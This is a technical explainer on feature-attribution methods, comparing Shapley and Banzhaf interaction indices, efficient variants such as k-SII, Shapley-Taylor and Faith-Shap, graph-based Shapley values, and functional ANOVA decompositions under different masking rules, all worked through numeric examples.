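Scoring the interaction of A and B is different from merging them into one feature. Forré and Jansma note that merging requires new dividends, computed on the smaller lattice in which the two features always appear together. These dividends give the merged feature a Shapley value of 2 + 3/2 = 3.5. The interaction score is instead −3.5, because A and B together add much less than the sum of their separate effects.

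Marc Roubens defined a parallel index that extends the Banzhaf value, another way to score players. It gives every context the same weight, so that

$$I_B(S)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{|R|-|S|}m(R).$$

The pair scores are again −3.5, 1.5 and 1.5, because with three features each pair has only two contexts and both indices weight them equally. The single scores are 1.75, 1.75 and 3.25, which add up to 6.75 instead of 6. The Banzhaf value satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency, which means that the score of a merged pair equals the sum of its members' scores. Merging A and B gives a feature with a Banzhaf value of 3.5, which equals 1.75 + 1.75. The Shapley value does not satisfy 2-efficiency, since the merged feature's Shapley value is also 3.5 but the separate values of A and B add up to 1.5 + 1.5 = 3.

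Both indices belong to a larger family. Let each feature outside S be available independently with probability p. The dividend of R then contributes only if all members of R outside S are available, so the expected derivative of S is

$$I_p(S)=\sum_{R\supseteq S}p^{\,|R|-|S|}\,m(R).$$

For the pair AB this is −2 − 3p. Setting p = 0 gives the dividend, −2, and p = 1 gives the dual coefficient, −5. The Banzhaf interaction index uses p = 1/2. The Shapley interaction index averages over all values of p from 0 to 1, and *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) uses this to compute the index for decision trees. The indices therefore differ in how many of the other features tend to be present when we measure an interaction.

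### The recursion axiom

Shapley's four axioms determine a unique attribution for single features but allow many interaction indices for groups. Tsai and colleagues report that linearity, symmetry and dummy alone require an index to be a weighted sum of discrete derivatives, with weights that depend only on the sizes of the set and its context. Determining those weights requires a further condition.

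*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players in cooperative games* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) added a recursion axiom in two equivalent versions. The first is the presence-minus-absence rule that the dividends also satisfy. The Shapley value of A in the game with B is 2.5 when C is present and 1 when C is absent, so the score of the pair AC is the difference, 1.5. The second expresses a set's interaction in terms of the interactions of its subsets, as *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) explains.

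The recursion axiom extends any rule for scoring single features to groups of features. Starting from Shapley values gives the Shapley interaction index, starting from Banzhaf values gives the Banzhaf interaction index, and starting from each feature's effect on an empty input gives the Harsanyi dividends. The axiom therefore doesn't justify Shapley-style averaging, because that averaging has to come from the single-feature scores.

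Fujimoto and colleagues call the axiom "tailor-made", and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) reports the criticism that its only purpose is to make the index unique. Fujimoto and colleagues replace it with a condition on partnerships, which are groups whose members have no effect until all of them are present. Such a group behaves like one player, so its interaction score should equal the score of the single player formed by merging its members. This requirement is more intuitive and leads to the same two indices.

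### Why the scores no longer add up

The Shapley values of A, B and C add up to 6, the whole value to be explained. The pair scores sum to −0.5 and the triple score is −3, so all the scores together total 2.5. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* notes, "efficiency" for the Shapley interaction index refers only to the scores of single features.

The total is wrong because the same dividend counts at several orders. The triple's −3 contributes −1 to each single feature, −1.5 to each pair and −3 to the triple itself, for a total of −10.5. In general, a dividend of a set with r members enters the scores with a total weight of

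$$\sum_{s=1}^{r}\binom{r}{s}\frac{1}{r-s+1}=\frac{2^{r+1}-2}{r+1},$$

which is 1, 2, 3.5 and 6 for sets of one to four features. If ten features pay 1 only when all are present, the scores of all their subsets add up to 186. A single score is still a sensible average of one interaction over its contexts. The scores simply cannot serve as shares of the output.

Three variants restore efficiency. Each assigns the dividend of any set with at most k members to that set, and they differ only in how they distribute the dividends of larger sets. They agree when those dividends are all zero. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this for models that are sums of terms with at most k features each, provided that the masking rule does not create nonzero dividends for larger sets. Masking that draws the missing features independently of the available ones does not create any.

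Bordt and von Luxburg's own variant is n-Shapley values, which others call k-SII. It keeps the Shapley interaction index for sets of the maximum size and corrects the smaller ones. At order 2, every feature gives up half of each pair score that involves it:

$$I^{(2)}(i)=I(i)-\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}I(\{i,j\}).$$

Each pair has two members, so the corrections cancel the sum of the pair scores exactly. A becomes 1.5 − ½(−3.5 + 1.5) = 2.5. For higher orders the same step repeats, with Bernoulli numbers as the coefficients. This is a sequence that begins 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30:

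$$I^{(k)}(S)=I^{(k-1)}(S)+B_{k-|S|}\sum_{\substack{R\supset S\\|R|=k}}I(R)\qquad\text{for }|S|<k.$$

The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues propose, gives every set below order k its plain dividend. Only sets of exactly k features absorb larger dividends. In a random order of arrival, the dividend of R goes to the last k members of R to arrive. Every subset of k members is equally likely to be last, so each receives the same share:

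$$I_{ST}(S)=m(S)+\sum_{\substack{R\supset S\\|R|>k}}\frac{m(R)}{\binom{|R|}{k}}\qquad\text{for }|S|=k.$$

The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point plus a remainder. Here the point is the empty input, the scores below order k are the derivatives, and the scores at order k are the remainder.

Faith-Shap, by Tsai and colleagues, treats the problem as regression. It looks for scores E(T) that reproduce v as well as possible when we add up the scores of all sets of at most k features inside S. For k = 1, the Shapley values are already the solution of such a regression. Faith-Shap keeps the same weights and minimizes

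$$\sum_{\varnothing\ne S\ne N}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Bigl(v(S)-\sum_{\substack{T\subseteq S\\|T|\le k}}E(T)\Bigr)^2,$$

under the condition that the fit is exact for the empty set and for N. The exact fit for these two sets guarantees efficiency. With s = |S| and r = |R|, the solution in terms of dividends is

$$E(S)=m(S)+(-1)^{k-s}\,\frac{s}{k+s}\binom{k}{s}\sum_{\substack{R\supset S\\r>k}}\frac{\binom{r-1}{k}}{\binom{r+k-1}{k+s}}\,m(R).$$

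For three features and k = 2, the triple's dividend enters each pair with weight 1/2 and each single feature with weight −1/6. k-SII has the same weights in this case, so the two methods agree on the example.

| Order-2 scores | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.25 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
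| k-SII | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Faith-Shap | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

When we reconstruct v from the efficient scores, Shapley-Taylor gives the correct values for single features but is off by 1 for every pair. For A and C, it gives 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 instead of 6. k-SII and Faith-Shap are off by 0.5 for every set except the empty and full sets. Six scores cannot represent seven independent dividends, so every method is wrong for at least one set.

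### Which axioms determine which index

All five indices satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy, so only the remaining requirements distinguish them. In the table, "no" means the index violates the requirement for some value functions when k is between 2 and n − 1.

| Index | Linearity, symmetry, dummy | Efficiency | Recursion | Interaction distribution | Best fit to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | Yes | Single features only | Yes | No | No |
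| Banzhaf interaction index | Yes | No, 2-efficiency instead | Yes | No | No |
| k-SII | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The indices in the first two rows each become unique once we fix the scores of single features and add recursion. Shapley-Taylor becomes unique under the four Shapley axioms plus interaction distribution. Dhamdhere and colleagues use a weaker version of this last axiom than the one the dividends satisfy. If a function is nonzero only when all of T is present, no set inside T with fewer than k members may receive any of its value, unless that set is T itself. Sets with exactly k members are exempt because, when T has more than k members, its dividend has to be assigned to smaller sets.

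Faith-Shap scores must satisfy the four Shapley axioms and solve a weighted regression. The best fit depends on the regression weights, and Tsai and colleagues prove that only one weighting satisfies all four axioms. Replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency gives every subset the same weight and yields a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, whose scores need not add up to v(N).

No combination of the requirements in the table uniquely determines k-SII, so its justification is weaker than those of the other two indices. Its scores are often close to those of Faith-Shap, however. Bordt and von Luxburg construct it from the Shapley interaction index, using Bernoulli numbers as coefficients so that the scores sum to the correct total. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023), whose *SHAP-IQ* estimates all of these indices from samples, describe the search for one unique Shapley interaction index as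 an open question.

### Four features that pay only together

A stricter test is a function that is 1 when all four of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero dividend is 1, for the full set. An order-2 explanation has no term for a set of four, so it must distribute the whole payoff over the four single features and six pairs.

The Shapley interaction index gives 1/4 to each feature and 1/(4 − 2 + 1) = 1/3 to each pair. Every feature belongs to three pairs, so its k-SII score is 1/4 − ½ · 3 · 1/3 = −1/4. Shapley-Taylor gives each single feature its dividend of 0 and divides the payoff equally among the six pairs, which makes 1/6 each. In the Faith-Shap formula, a pair gets 2/4 · 3/5 = 3/10 and a single feature gets −2/3 · 3/10 = −1/5. All three sets of scores add up to 1:

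- k-SII: 4 · (−1/4) + 6 · 1/3 = 1
- Shapley-Taylor: 4 · 0 + 6 · 1/6 = 1
- Faith-Shap: 4 · (−1/5) + 6 · 3/10 = 1

The k-SII result follows from the recursive definition. Bordt and von Luxburg also print a closed formula, but its binomial coefficient does not match that definition. The closed formula would give 1/12 for a single feature, and the scores would then add up to 7/3.

The negative single-feature scores correct the prediction, even though no feature ever lowers the output. Positive pair scores predict a payoff as soon as two features are present, when the true value is still 0, and the negative scores cancel part of that payoff. The table shows what each explanation predicts for sets of different sizes.

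| Features present | True value | k-SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | −1/5 |
| 2 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1/10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/10 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor is exact for single features but predicts half the payoff for any three features, whose actual payoff is zero. By the criterion that Faith-Shap minimizes, the total error is 0.271 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.146 for k-SII and 0.138 for Faith-Shap. Faith-Shap must have the lowest error by this criterion, so it is more informative that k-SII comes close without optimizing the fit.

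Each index averages I_p(S), the index with availability p, over p. The pair scores differ because each index weights the values of p differently. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that every index that averages derivatives with non-negative weights depending only on set sizes is such an average over p. Tsai and colleagues give the weighting for the top order of Faith-Shap. The weightings for pairs are as follows.

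| Pair score | Weight on p | AB in the three-feature example | Any pair of the four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | p = 0 only | −2 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 2(1 − p) | −3 | 1/6 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | p = 1/2 only | −3.5 | 1/4 |
| Faith-Shap, k = 2 | 6p(1 − p) | −3.5 | 3/10 |
| Shapley interaction index and k-SII, k = 2 | Equal for all p | −3.5 | 1/3 |
| Chaining interaction index | 2p | −4 | 1/2 |
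| Dual coefficient | p = 1 only | −5 | 1 |

Marichal and Roubens's chaining interaction index, which is less common, emphasizes nearly complete inputs. With three features, the score of AB depends only on the average p, which is 1/2 for Faith-Shap, Banzhaf and k-SII, so these three agree. With four features, a pair has no effect unless the two others are present, so the pair's score is the average of p². Faith-Shap gives less weight to very high values of p than k-SII does, so the Faith-Shap score is slightly lower. Shapley-Taylor emphasizes nearly empty inputs, where a four-way effect rarely appears.

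The scores also depend on k. For the same function, k-SII changes as follows.

| Maximum order | Single feature | Pair | Triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | – | – | – |
| 2 | −1/4 | 1/3 | – | – |
| 3 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/2 | – |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As the order rises, the scores of single features go from positive to negative to zero, and the pair score also changes sign. At order 4 the scores equal the dividends again, and the explanation shows how simple the function is. A pair score at order 2 therefore has to be interpreted as part of the whole explanation, and comparing scores from explanations of different orders can mislead. Bordt and von Luxburg use this as a diagnostic. If the scores change when the order rises, the model contains larger interactions. Their random forest for an income-prediction task relied on interactions of very high order, so folding large dividends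 into small sets is a practical concern too.

### A disagreement about small inputs

Tsai and colleagues use an example with eleven workers to argue against Shapley-Taylor. A lone worker earns nothing. A group of two or more earns 1 per worker, minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because two people may fail to cooperate. All eleven together earn 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Tsai and colleagues argue that a good explanation should give each worker about 1 and each pair about −0.1.

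| Order-2 scores | Each worker | Each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.091 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51 | −0.113 |

The pair scores differ because the indices weight a few unusual contexts differently. In the empty context, with no colleagues present, two workers have a derivative of 1.9, since neither earns anything alone. With one colleague present, the derivative is −1.1, and in every other context it is −0.1. The empty context gets 18% of the weight in Shapley-Taylor, 10% in the Shapley interaction index and 4.5% in Faith-Shap. These differences are enough to turn a small negative score into zero or a positive one.

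If the deduction per pair rises to 0.2, all eleven workers together earn exactly 0. Shapley-Taylor then gives 0 to every worker and every pair, even though any group of two to ten workers earns something. This is a serious weakness in an explanation that should describe how the model behaves across many inputs.

The example doesn't show which index is better, however, because Tsai and colleagues built it around an exception at the smallest group size. A lone worker earns nothing, and only Shapley-Taylor gives this value, while Faith-Shap predicts 0.95. The dividend, which Shapley-Taylor preserves below order k, is better for learning what a feature does alone, and Faith-Shap is better for getting a short formula that predicts v on most subsets. A score of −0.091 is also weak evidence about why the workers hinder each other, and interpreting it as redundancy would require more.

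### Shapley values on graphs

Dividing each dividend equally seems natural on the lattice of subsets, where all members of a set have the same position. In other hierarchies they may not. Some groups might be impossible, or a group might form only through certain intermediate groups. Forré and Jansma extend the Shapley value to directed acyclic multigraphs, the networks of arrows on which they also define Möbius inversion. The players are the nodes without incoming arrows. Each node y has a contribution m(y), and player i receives a share in proportion to the number of paths from i to y:

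$$\phi(i)=\sum_{y}\frac{\pi(i,y)}{\sum_j\pi(j,y)}\,m(y),$$

where π(i, y) counts the paths and j runs over all players. On the lattice of subsets without the empty set, a path from one feature to a set y adds the other members of y one at a time. There are (|y| − 1)! orders in which to add them, the same number for every member, so each member receives 1/|y| and the formula reduces to the ordinary Shapley value.

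Forré and Jansma prove that three axioms determine this formula:

1. Linearity: if a value function is a weighted sum of others, so are its Shapley values.
2. Weak elements: removing groups whose contribution is zero does not change anyone's share, as long as the removal preserves the number of paths between the remaining nodes.
3. Flat hierarchy: if only players and final groups remain, each player's share of a group's contribution is proportional to the number of arrows from the player to the group.

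The proof takes one node y at a time and considers a value function whose contribution is 1 at y and 0 at every other node. Every intermediate group is then a weak element, so we can remove them all. We replace each route through a removed group with a direct arrow to preserve the paths. Two routes between the same nodes become two parallel arrows, which is why the theory needs multigraphs. The flat hierarchy axiom gives the shares for y, and linearity combines the results for all nodes.

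These three axioms imply efficiency, symmetry and the rule that a player without any effect gets nothing. The converse fails because the classical axioms permit more than one solution on general graphs. In one of Forré and Jansma's examples, three players each earn 1 alone. Players 1 and 2 can form a pair, which earns 2, and player 3 can join only that pair. All three together earn 7. The pair contributes nothing beyond its members, so the only joint contribution is 7 − 3 = 4, from the full group.

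Each player has one path to the full group, so each gets a third of the joint contribution of 4 and a Shapley value of 7/3. Giving player 3 two thirds of the joint contribution and the other two a sixth each would yield values of 5/3, 5/3 and 11/3. An older definition, which averages over chains of growing groups, produces these values. The classical axioms allow this division because symmetry applies only to players who can trade places without changing the graph. Players 1 and 2 can, but player 3 has a different position. On the lattice of subsets any two features can trade places, so symmetry is enough to rule out such an unequal division there.

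Forré and Jansma consider the equal division fairer because the pair of players 1 and 2 achieves nothing and should not affect the result. This argument works well in the example, but in other cases adding a group that contributes nothing can increase a player's share. The added group can create a second route from the player to another group, and both routes count even if they pass through groups that contribute nothing. The axiom ensures that removing a weak element while keeping its paths doesn't change the Shapley values, but leaving that element out of the graph from the start might change them.

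Efficiency also means something different when a graph has no single largest group. In another example, two players must solve two puzzles, and each can take only one. Alone, the players earn 2 and 1. Together they earn 4 or 5, depending on who takes which puzzle. The two assignments contribute 4 − 3 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2. The players share these contributions equally, so their Shapley values are 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 and 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. These values add up to 6, the sum of all contributions in the graph, although the players can earn at most 5.

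## Functional ANOVA: the same inversion applied to functions and variances

Dividends and Shapley interaction indices describe one value function at a time, often for a single prediction, so their values can change from one prediction to the next. Functional ANOVA decomposes the whole model into a sum of a constant, a function of each input variable, a function of each pair, and so on up to a function of all the variables together. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the decomposition in 1948 for independent inputs. Ilya Sobol' used it in the early 1990s to measure how much each input matters, and Charles Stone and Giles Hooker extended it to dependent inputs.

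The terms come from a recursion with two steps, averaging and subtracting. The constant is the model's average output. To get the main effect of the first input, hold that input fixed, average the output over all the others and subtract the constant. To get the effect of a pair, hold both inputs fixed, average over the rest and subtract the constant and the two main effects. For a model F and any set S of inputs,

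$$F_S(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(x_S,X_{-S})\bigr],\qquad f_S(x)=F_S(x)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}f_T(x),$$

where x_S holds the fixed values and X_{−S} stands for the random values of the other inputs. With all inputs fixed there is nothing left to average, so F_N is F itself and the terms add up to the model.

### Each term is a dividend

Averaging out the inputs outside S is a masking rule. At a fixed input x, the masked predictions therefore form a value function, v(S) = F_S(x), and Fumagalli and colleagues prove that its dividends are the terms of the functional ANOVA at x. The proof is an induction on the size of S. For the empty set, both the term and the dividend equal v(none). If they agree for all sets smaller than S, then

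$$f_S(x)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}f_T(x)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}m(T)=m(S).$$

The proof doesn't use the fact that F_S is an average, so any other way of masking the missing inputs gives the same identity with different terms.

The AND of two fair, independent bits shows how much the masking rule matters. The output is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, and we want to explain the output at (1,1). If masking sets a bit to 0, the prediction is 1 with both bits available and 0 otherwise. If masking averages over the bit's two values, the prediction is 1/4 with no bits available, 1/2 with one and 1 with both.

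| Term at (1,1) | Zero baseline | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1/4 |
| First bit | 0 | 1/4 |
| Second bit | 0 | 1/4 |
| Pair | 1 | 1/4 |

The two columns explain the same model at the same input. With a zero baseline, the pair gets the whole output. With averaging, each main effect is 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, and the pair gets 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 1/4.

With averaging, each main effect of AND is +1/4 when its bit is 1 and −1/4 when it is 0. The pair term is +1/4 when the bits agree and −1/4 when they differ, which is the pattern of XOR with its sign reversed. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that OR has the same main effects and an interaction of the same strength, so AND and OR are both XOR modified by main effects. They call the two interactions identical, but the signs are opposite, because the pair term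 of OR is −1/4 when the bits agree.

Under averaging, XOR is therefore the pure interaction, with no main effects. With a zero baseline, the pure interaction is AND, and XOR at (1,1) has a dividend of 1 for each feature and −2 for the pair.

### Baseline, marginal and conditional masking

Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three masking rules by how much of the data's distribution they use. Baseline masking replaces the missing inputs with fixed values. Marginal masking draws them from their own joint distribution, regardless of the available inputs, as in the recursion above. Conditional masking draws them from their distribution given the available inputs, so that

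$$F_S(x)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[F(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

A linear model with two correlated inputs shows how conditional masking differs from the other two. Let F = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where both inputs are Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let the baseline be 0.

| Masking | First input | Second input | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | β₁x₁ | β₂x₂ | 0 |
| Marginal | β₁x₁ | β₂x₂ | 0 |
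| Conditional | (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁ | (β₂ + β₁ρ)x₂ | −β₂ρx₁ − β₁ρx₂ |

Conditional masking produces an interaction even though the model only adds its inputs. When only x₁ is available, the best guess for x₂ is ρx₁, and the main effect of x₁ includes this guess. The main effect of x₂ also includes a guess for x₁. When both inputs are available, the guesses are no longer needed, and the pair term subtracts them. With both coefficients equal to 1 and ρ = 0.5, each main effect at (1,1) is 1.5 and the pair term is −1.

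Under conditional masking, an input that the model ignores can receive nonzero terms. If β₂ = 0, x₂ gets a main effect of β₁ρx₂ and the pair gets an interaction of −β₁ρx₂. These terms correctly describe what x₂ reveals about the output, but they are not evidence that the model combines the two inputs. A conditional interaction therefore does not establish a mechanism in the network.

The correlation has some effect under marginal masking too. If the model also contains a product β₁₂x₁x₂, the model's average output is β₁₂ρ. This constant is subtracted from each main effect and added to the pair term.

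The three rules sometimes agree. For a linear model, marginal masking equals baseline masking with the baseline at the mean. For independent inputs, marginal masking equals conditional masking. If the inputs are independent and the model is linear in each input separately, all three rules agree when the baseline is the mean. AND is the product x₁x₂, which is linear in each bit, so setting each bit's baseline to its mean of 1/2 reproduces the four quarters, even though a bit is never 1/2.

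### Unrealistic inputs

Marginal masking ignores the dependence between the available and the missing inputs. To mask the temperature on a January day, it also draws temperatures from July, so the model has to predict for a hot day in January. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, warn that such extrapolation can make the averages inaccurate, especially for flexible models such as neural networks. Baseline masking has the same problem whenever the baseline values do not fit the available ones.

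As an extreme case, suppose two fair bits are always equal in the data. The models x₁ and x₁x₂ then give the same output on every input that can occur. At (1,1), marginal masking gives both models a constant of 1/2, but it assigns the other 1/2 to the first bit for x₁ and to the pair for x₁x₂. It can tell the models apart only because it evaluates them at (0,1) and (1,0), where the data don't constrain their outputs. Conditional masking uses only inputs that can occur, so it gives both models the same terms: 1/2 for each bit and −1/2 for the pair.

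Neither result is wrong. If we want to know how the function works, its behavior at (1,0) is relevant. If training left that behavior to chance, an interaction found there may disappear when we retrain the model. Conditional masking avoids relying on that behavior, but we have to estimate the distribution of the missing inputs given every combination of available ones.

Herbinger and colleagues also describe accumulated local effects, an intermediate method for single inputs. It measures how the prediction changes when an input moves slightly, averages these changes over data points with similar values of that input, and adds up the averages along the input's range. This keeps the inputs given to the model close to real data points.

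### Splitting the variance of independent inputs

When inputs are independent, each term f_S averages to zero over any one of its own inputs, i, and this property gives functional ANOVA its name. Averaging F_T over i gives F_{T∖i}, the masked function without i. F_T and F_{T∖i} have opposite signs in the alternating sum for f_S, so they cancel after averaging.

It follows that any two different terms are uncorrelated. One of their two sets contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging the product of the terms over that input first gives zero. The terms are orthogonal, in the language of the field, and their variances add up:

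$$\mathrm{Var}\,F(X)=\sum_{S\neq\varnothing}\sigma_S^2,\qquad \sigma_S^2=\mathrm{Var}\,f_S(X).$$

The AND function has a variance of 1/4 · 3/4 = 3/16. Each of its three non-constant terms is +1/4 or −1/4 with equal probability, so each has a variance of 1/16. The pair's interaction term therefore accounts for a third of the total variance.

This split is again a Möbius inversion. Let v(S) be the variance that the inputs in S explain, which is the variance of the best prediction of F from those inputs. It is the sum of σ²_T over all non-empty subsets T of S, so the dividends of v are the variances σ²_S. These can never be negative, so they lose the sign of an interaction. For example, AND and OR both split into three parts of 1/16, although their pair terms have opposite signs.

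Sobol' indices summarize these variances. The closed index of a set of inputs is the sum of the variances of all terms that use only inputs from the set. The total index sums the variances of terms that use at least one input from the set, and the superset measure sums those of terms that use every input in it. Owen and Prieur (2016) explain in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* that a large closed index shows that an input is important, and a small total index shows that it is unimportant.

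Art Owen connected the indices to the Shapley value in 2014. If explained variance is the value function, input j has the Shapley value

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{\sigma_S^2}{|S|},$$

the usual equal division of dividends. The closed index counts only the input's own term, the total index counts all its interactions in full, and the Shapley value counts a share of each interaction. It therefore always lies between the other two. For each bit in AND, the closed index is 1/3 of the variance, the Shapley value 1/2 and the total index 2/3. Only the Shapley values add up to 1.

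### Covariances between dependent inputs

When inputs are dependent, the ANOVA terms are no longer guaranteed to be orthogonal, but Möbius inversion still works. Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the coalitional decomposition of parameters of interest*, show that explained variances and other quantities, such as the covariance of two model outputs, have a valid Möbius decomposition under any dependence. Independence also guarantees that every contribution to the variance is non-negative, so we can read the contributions as percentages.

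This reading fails for the sum x₁ + x₂ of two Gaussian inputs, each with variance 1, whose correlation is 0.5. The sum has variance 3. Each input alone explains 2.25 of it, because it also predicts part of the other input, so the pair's dividend is 3 − 2.25 − 2.25 = −1.5. As shares of the variance, the three contributions are 75%, 75% and −50%.

Fumagalli and colleagues identify the source of the negative number. The dividend of a set S is the variance of its term plus the covariances of all pairs of different terms whose sets together make up S:

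$$m(S)=\mathrm{Var}\,f_S(X)+\sum_{\substack{L\cup L'=S\\L\neq L'}}\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(f_L(X),f_{L'}(X)\bigr).$$

In the example, the pair term has a variance of 0.75. The covariance between the two main effects, counted in both orders, adds 2.25, and the covariances between the main effects and the pair term subtract 4.5.

Changing the masking rule can reverse the sign of the pair's dividend. With marginal masking, the masked functions are x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, so the dividend becomes 3 − 1 − 1 = +1. The model and data are the same, and the model still has no interaction.

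| Value function for x₁ + x₂, ρ = 0.5 | x₁ | x₂ | Both | Pair's dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the conditional prediction | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Variance of the marginal prediction | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1 |

This casts doubt on one of Fumagalli and colleagues' interpretations. They used marginal masking on a model of California house prices, found a negative variance dividend for latitude and longitude, and took it to indicate redundancy. But with marginal masking, two positively correlated inputs have a positive dividend if the model adds them, and the dividend can be negative when the main effects of two inputs partly cancel across the data. The dividend's sign alone is not enough to distinguish such dependence from interaction.

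Owen and Prieur recommend the Shapley value of explained variance for dependent inputs. An additional input never reduces the variance that a set explains, so no Shapley value can be negative. The method also avoids the restrictions that other methods place on the distribution. The order of the indices can change, however, as *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) notes for correlated Gaussian inputs. In the example, each input explains 2.25 alone, has a Shapley value of 1.5, and adds only 0.75 once the other is known, so the "total" effect is now the smallest of the three numbers.

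The Shapley value again credits inputs for the information they carry about the output, even if the model doesn't use them. If the model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and the inputs have correlation ρ, x₂ still receives ρ²/2 of the variance. Owen and Prieur accept this, arguing that if each of two inputs determines the other exactly, the output can be written as a function of either one, so equal scores are reasonable.

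### Hooker's conditions

Stone and Hooker took a different route. They kept the sum of terms but replaced the averaging step with a condition on the terms. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a proper subset of its inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f_S(X)\,g(X_T)\bigr]=0\qquad\text{for all }T\subsetneq S\text{ and all functions }g.$$

A pair term therefore cannot contain any part that is a function of only one of its inputs. Terms whose sets are not nested, such as two main effects, may still correlate. Researchers call this condition hierarchical orthogonality, and for independent inputs it gives Hoeffding's terms. For the linear Gaussian model it gives β₁x₁, β₂x₂ and no interaction, so the artifact of conditional masking disappears.

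The approaches all give different terms for AND when its input bits are dependent. If each bit is still fair but the two agree with probability 3/4, their correlation is 0.5 and the average output is 3/8. The terms at (1,1) are as follows:

| Method | Constant | Each bit | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal masking | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Conditional masking | 3/8 | 3/8 | −1/8 |
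| Hooker's conditions | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Conditional masking gives AND a negative interaction. When one bit is 1, the other is likely to be 1 too, so each main effect is large and the pair term has to subtract the excess. Under Hooker's conditions, the pair term is 1/8 when the bits agree and −3/8 when they differ. Its average given either bit is 3/4 · 1/8 − 1/4 · 3/8 = 0, as the conditions require.

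The variance of this AND is 15/64. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) divides each term's contribution into a structural part (its own variance) and a correlative part (its covariances with terms whose sets are not nested with its own). Each bit contributes a structural 4/64 and a correlative 2/64, and the pair contributes 3/64. Inverting the explained variances instead gives 9/64 for each bit and −3/64 for the pair.

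Even under Hooker's conditions, an input's total contribution can be negative. For x₁ + 3x₂ with a correlation of −0.5, x₁ has a structural part of 1 and a correlative part of −1.5, for a total of −0.5. Owen and Prieur object that an input the model never uses would score 0 and so rank above x₁. This objection applies to the combined score, since reporting the two parts separately shows that the model uses x₁ and that the effect of x₁ tends to offset that of x₂.

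### When the decomposition exists

Hooker's terms are unique only if the inputs are not too dependent. If two inputs are always equal, for example, we can move any effect from one to the other. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur, in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011), require that, however the inputs are split into two groups, the joint density never fall below a fixed fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. Owen and Prieur show that this condition fails when the joint distribution excludes a region that the inputs' separate distributions allow, as when one design parameter must never exceed another. They show that it also fails for Gaussian inputs with any nonzero correlation.

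Il Idrissi and colleagues replace the density requirement with two others. The first implies that no group of inputs exactly determines another group unless it contains that group. The second is that a matrix with a row and a column for every group of inputs must be positive definite. Its diagonal entries are 1, and each other entry is minus the largest correlation between functions of the two groups, after removing everything that depends only on the inputs they share. Two Gaussian inputs meet both requirements whenever their correlation is strictly between −1 and 1, which is a clear improvement on the density requirement.

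Il Idrissi and colleagues call their conditions very mild, but the second becomes demanding with more inputs. For three Gaussian inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.5, the matrix entries are −0.5 between two single inputs, −0.58 between one input and the pair of the other two, and −0.33 between two overlapping pairs. Over these six groups, the entries add up to 6 − 3 − 3.46 − 2 = −2.46, which is impossible for a positive definite matrix. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the decomposition even for this moderate dependence, though the decomposition may still exist because the conditions are sufficient, not necessary.

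Let M_S be the sum of all the terms whose inputs lie in S. Möbius inversion again gives the term for S as the alternating sum of M_T over the subsets T of S. For the linear Gaussian model, M₁ is β₁x₁, while the conditional average given x₁ is (β₁ + β₂ρ)x₁. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that conditional averages produce their decomposition for every model only if the inputs are mutually independent. They also acknowledge that orthogonality within nested sets is a choice and that another choice could give different terms.

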